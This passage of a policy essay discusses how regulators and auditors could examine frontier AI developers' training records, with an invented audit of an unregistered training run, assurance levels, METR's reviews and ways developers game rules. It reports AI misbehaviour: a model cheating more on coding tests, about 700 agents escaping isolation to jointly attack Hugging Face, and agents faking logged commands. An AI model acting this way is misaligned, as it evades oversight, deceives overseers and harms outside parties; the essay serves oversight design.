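Critics of confidential filing worry that developers may tell the regulator a great deal while the public learns almost nothing. The Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* quotes Stephany Kim, a legal fellow, who argues that AI developers should not be "deciding what the public gets to know" about their own products. Under confidential filing, the agency would make many of those decisions instead. It could leak the records, lack the staff to read them, or keep its findings to itself.

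Records held by a regulator can leak. In 2016 hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and traded on unpublished company results. A regulator that held every developer's loss curves and data mixtures would be an attractive target, because one break-in could expose the whole industry. Keeping raw records with the developer or spreading them among custodians limits the damage.

Staff shortages are likely too. ARI, which wants the government to lead examinations, concedes that the government "probably cannot sustain the throughput" for continuous examination of every developer and type of risk. If filings go unread, the public may assume that experts are checking records when nobody is. The agency should therefore have to publish how many filings it received, how many its staff examined and how long the examinations took, since none of these figures would reveal a developer's secrets.

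When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, according to the Federal Reserve's later review. The findings covered many of the bank's problems, but they were confidential, so depositors did not know about them. ARI would model its oversight team on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, so it could leave the public uninformed in the same way. Bank supervisors have a good reason for secrecy, because publishing every criticism of a bank could cause a run on deposits, but an AI developer does not face quite the same danger.

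ARI proposes annual reports that combine several developers' figures, so the public could learn something about the industry without companies being named. Combining figures protects secrets poorly when few developers file. If there were only two, each could subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. With three or four, rivals could often make a good guess. The public also couldn't learn from a combined report which company has a problem.

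A better safeguard is to write the public tier into the law, so that neither the developer nor the agency can withhold it. The law could also set a deadline, perhaps 90 days, for publishing a summary of any finding that a developer broke the rules. The developer could ask for specific redactions, and a court or independent reviewer would settle disagreements. If the agency needed longer because of an investigation or a security risk, it would have to announce that it was withholding a finding and set a date to reconsider.

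## Examining the records and guarding against gaming

Someone still has to work out whether a developer's records are true and what they mean. A developer can explain away almost any single oddity, so most of the work is comparing records with each other.

### A worked examination

In this invented example, an auditor examines run 31. According to the developer's register, the run consisted of 2,000 steps of reinforcement learning on coding and office work and took 50 days on 4,096 GPUs.

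The auditor starts with the compute account. The developer's 6,000-GPU cluster had 7.2 million GPU-hours available over those 50 days. Run 31 used 4.9 million, small experiments used 1.5 million, and repairs and idle time took up 0.3 million. That leaves 0.5 million GPU-hours unexplained. Even at half the per-GPU speed Meta achieved with Llama 3, those hours would be enough for about 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP, well above the suggested 10²³ minimum for an entry in the register. The developer replies that some jobs were probably mislabelled, which is plausible.

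Next the auditor reads 15 random entries from the 60 in the log of restarts and interventions. One, at step 1,510, records a routine restart. A routine restart should load a checkpoint that the run saved, but the fingerprint in this entry matches none of run 31's checkpoints.

The auditor then compares the developer's forecasts with its results on a test of 400 hacking tasks:

| Step | Forecast | 90% band | Score |
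|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 22% | 17–27% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 20–32% | 27% |
| 1,500 | 29% | 22–36% | 31% |
| 2,000 | 31% | 23–39% | 46% |

The developer had escalated the last result, as it should have, but closed the review with a note that test questions had probably leaked into the training data. To check this, the auditor tests two checkpoints on 200 new hacking tasks that the developer has never seen. The checkpoint from step 1,500 scores 30% and the final model scores 44%. A leak would have raised the score on the old tasks but not on the new ones, so the model did get better at hacking.

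The auditor also regrades 600 stored coding episodes, half from before step 1,510 and half from after it, by rerunning the original tests on the model's code. The model cheated in 2% of the earlier episodes and 7% of the later ones. The log shows no change to the graders or environments in between.

The auditor now knows that something happened around step 1,510, but not what. The auditor interviews the engineers separately and asks them to describe that week before they see the log, so that they can't fit their accounts to it. The engineer who restarted the run says a colleague on the security team supplied a better checkpoint. The colleague explains that the team had copied run 31's weights at step 600, trained the copy on 40 hacking environments, and averaged the result with the main run's weights. The side run took three weeks on 1,000 GPUs, or 504,000 GPU-hours, which accounts for the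 gap. The colleague had thought of it as an experiment that didn't need registering.

| Record | What it showed | Harmless explanation it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Compute account | 0.5 million unexplained GPU-hours | Mislabelled jobs |
| Restart log | Weights from outside the run | An error in the fingerprint |
| Forecasts and scores | A score 7 points above the band | Leaked test questions |
| Regraded episodes | More cheating after step 1,510 | Harder tasks late in the run |
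| Interviews | An unregistered side run | An honest misunderstanding |

The auditor should also verify what was said in the interviews. The scheduler's records should show the side run's jobs, and averaging the two sets of weights again should closely reproduce the checkpoint loaded at step 1,510.

The developer's software sampled episodes only from registered runs, so no episodes survive from the side run, and the auditor cannot tell whether that run taught the model to cheat. The auditor also cannot tell from the records whether the developer made an honest mistake or tried to hide the training, though messages from the time might settle that.

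### Four levels of assurance

The confidence such an examination deserves depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues' *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The paper attaches very high uncertainty to its cost estimates.

| Level | Typical work | Estimated cost | Can detect | Cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months testing one system, with some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed runs; abilities that are hard to draw out; deliberate concealment |
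| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with samples of training logs, compute records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Careless safety practices; cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed runs; problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years of oversight with full access to models and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed runs, if compute accounting is good enough | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
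| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification by independent teams, with hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

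The examination of run 31 is closest to AAL-2, yet it uncovered an unregistered run. According to the table, finding such runs is assured only from AAL-3 upwards. The auditor was lucky that the side run used a cluster the auditor already knew about and that its staff answered questions honestly. If the team had rented chips through another company, the compute account would have balanced.

A correct finding about one model can also mislead people about the whole company. In one version of this problem, which Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness", an auditor confirms that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier internal model. Findings also go out of date at different speeds. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest and conclusions about governance slowest. Auditors could reasonably repeat model tests at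 every major stage of training and review approval procedures once or twice a year.

### What outside reviewers have seen

METR carried out several of the most detailed outside reviews of 2025 and 2026. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and free tokens. Its access has grown considerably but has mostly involved models, transcripts, documents and interviews rather than detailed training records.

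The early reviews checked arguments that the developer had already made. In October 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and provided more evidence in writing and in conversation. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which relied on similar access, found that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 generally represented its evidence clearly.

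METR went further in a pilot in February and March 2026. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. METR could then run its own studies of the models' capabilities and alignment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running autonomously without anyone knowing.

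A minor error at Anthropic shows why reviewers need raw data as well as summaries. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also criticized the survey's small sample and framing, and concluded that the report's evidence did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. METR still agreed with the claim because of evidence that had appeared since. Anthropic also relied on internal evaluations and monitoring that it had not published, and METR (2026) did not review whether withholding them was appropriate.

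#### The Hugging Face investigation

In the summer of 2026, two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

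The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a wider set, bringing the total to about 1,300. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board.

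The investigators lacked some important evidence. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that the investigators could not query, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident, even for its own researchers. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators had to reconstruct them. The Decoder reported that METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, but the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could describe what the agents did, but they would have needed reward logs and episodes from earlier training to determine whether it had rewarded similar behaviour.

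The investigation also revealed two practical problems for anyone planning to audit training logs:

- Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was studying. The analysis used about $400,000 in free API credits over the six days, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues estimated for a whole AAL-1 audit.
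- More than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that METR found were small experiments and easy to spot, but a more capable model might do better. The software that writes the log should therefore run where the model can't reach it.

#### Access without publication

METR's longest visit was to Anthropic, from August to October 2026. Its staff spent eleven weeks there, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish its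 main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers can judge how much they have to take on trust.

The visit also showed that wording can matter a lot when a result is close to a threshold. In its public report in August, Anthropic put the research speedup from AI at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup exceeded twofold. From figures in that version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public would have learned much more if Anthropic had been required to report the estimate with its range, instead of whether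 it was above or below the threshold.

### Why automatic alarms need care

An auditor who can't examine every run this closely might use software to choose which ones to look at. The software could, for instance, flag a run when the gap between reward and a separate check suddenly widens. But serious faults are probably rare, so even good software will mostly flag sound runs.

Suppose 1 run in 200 has a serious fault, and an alarm catches 90% of faulty runs but also goes off for 5% of sound ones. Out of 10,000 runs, 50 are faulty and 9,950 are sound. The alarm flags 45 of the faulty runs and about 498 of the sound ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real. If the auditor acts only when two independent alarms of this quality both go off, the figure rises to about 62%:

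| Rule for acting | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm goes off | 45 | 498 | 8% |
| Two independent alarms both go off | 41 | 25 | 62% |
| Both go off, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 41 | 249 | 14% |

The stricter rule misses 19% of the faulty runs instead of 10%. It also depends on the alarms being independent, which they often won't be in training. A routine change of grader could disturb both the reward curve and the monitor's flags, setting off both alarms. If both alarms rely on the same log, one false entry could keep either from going off. An auditor would do better to pair alarms that use different sources, such as the scheduler's record of GPU-hours and a capability test on a saved checkpoint.

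The share of single alarms that are real depends heavily on how common serious faults are, which nobody knows. If 1 run in 20 were faulty, about 49% would be real.

A developer with 20 runs a year would get about one false alarm annually from a single detector and about 40 from 40 detectors. An alarm should therefore lead to a quick question, such as a request for that week's intervention log, and never to an automatic penalty.

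### How developers could game the rules

A developer doesn't have to forge records to mislead an auditor. It can keep accurate records and arrange for them to look good.

In the best-known precedent, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen in 2015 of selling diesel cars with software that recognized the official emissions test from signals such as steering wheel position and speed. The software ran the emissions controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official readings were accurate, but only for test conditions. Researchers at West Virginia University had helped expose the problem by driving the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment.

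One way AI developers could game a compute threshold is to split a large run into pieces that each fall below it. Counting compute across a model's whole lineage removes most of the benefit of splitting, but only if the register is complete. Run 31's side run would have been left out of the count, whether or not anyone intended that.

Developers could also choose flattering metrics. If a developer runs ten equally good versions of a test and reports only the best result, it will overstate the model's score by about 1.5 standard errors on average. For a model that scores 30% on 400 tasks, the overstatement is about 3.5 percentage points. On a safety test, the developer could report the version that makes the model look least dangerous.

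Tuning to the reported number is harder to detect. If a regulator always looks at the same 20 environments, engineers have a reason to fix those and neglect the rest. This can happen without dishonesty, because people tend to work on the numbers their managers watch.

Finally, a developer could stop measuring, for example by retiring a monitor that keeps finding cheating and calling the change an upgrade. The rule could require the developer to run the old and new monitors side by side for a while, but it also needs a consequence for missing data.

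| Problem | Main reply |
|---|---|
| Splitting runs | Lineage totals, backed by whistleblower protection |
| Flattering metrics | Random sampling from all results, including unreported ones |
| Tuning to the reported number | Tests that the auditor chooses |
| Ceasing to measure | Adverse inference when records are missing |
| Hiding problems for fear of punishment | No penalty for truthful disclosure alone |

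#### Tests that the auditor chooses

The Volkswagen case is good evidence for this reply, because a test the company had not planned for exposed what the standard test missed. The EPA responded by telling carmakers it might test their vehicles under other driving conditions, and the EU added on-road tests. An AI auditor can likewise write new tasks, as in the examination of run 31. A model may still recognize that it is being tested, even if its developer never intended it to.

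A developer would have an incentive to hire a lenient auditor. Under ARI's proposal, the government would at first do all the examinations itself. If a good market for private auditors emerged, each developer would eventually choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another. The government would always keep doing some examinations itself, which would let it compare the auditors' findings with its own.

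#### Random sampling

Sampling has a firm mathematical basis. If an auditor checks 100 random records and finds no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 3%. METR's check of 100 messages shows that sampling can also test whether a set of AI records is complete. But the sample has to come from a full list of records. For example, a random sample of run 31's stored episodes could never have included one from the side run.

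#### Adverse inference

An adverse inference is an assumption that missing evidence would have been unfavourable to whoever should have kept it. Brundage and colleagues recommend drawing one when a company refuses access without a good reason, and they point to similar practice in financial auditing. Under the international standard ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence must qualify the opinion on a company's accounts or decline to give one.

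That rule works in finance partly because lenders and investors take notice of a qualified opinion. An AI developer might lose nothing from one unless the law attached a consequence to it. For run 31, the regulator could presume that the side run had taught the model to cheat, and could restrict the model's use until the developer retested it. How strongly the regulator presumes this should depend on how the records disappeared. US federal courts reserve the harshest inferences about lost electronic evidence for parties that meant to deprive the other side of it, and a disk failure should count less against a developer than a deletion the day after a request for the records.

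#### Whistleblower protection

Employees may be the only people outside management who know about a training run on undeclared chips. ARI proposes protecting whistleblowers by law and letting their reports trigger an examination. Brundage and colleagues also suggest paying bounties, including for information about unaccounted compute.

The evidence for paying whistleblowers is fairly good. The economists Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied frauds at large US companies and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs in other ways too, so payment may not explain the whole gap. It is less clear how much legal protection achieves without payment.

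#### No penalty for truthful disclosure alone

If every reported problem leads to a fine, developers will look for fewer problems. METR faced a similar tension when it investigated an incident at OpenAI. It acknowledges that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents affected its judgement calls in drafting and editing the report.

Aviation's confidential reporting system is a useful model. Since 1976 NASA has collected safety reports from pilots and others, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them within ten days. The system receives tens of thousands of reports a year, which is good evidence that people will use one, though it is harder to show how many accidents it has prevented.

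The protection should cover the disclosure, but not everything it reveals. If run 31's developer had itself discovered the side run and reported it promptly, the regulator could have required a late register entry and new safety tests without imposing a fine. A developer that found the side run and didn't report it, or blamed leaked test questions while knowing they weren't the cause, should get no protection.
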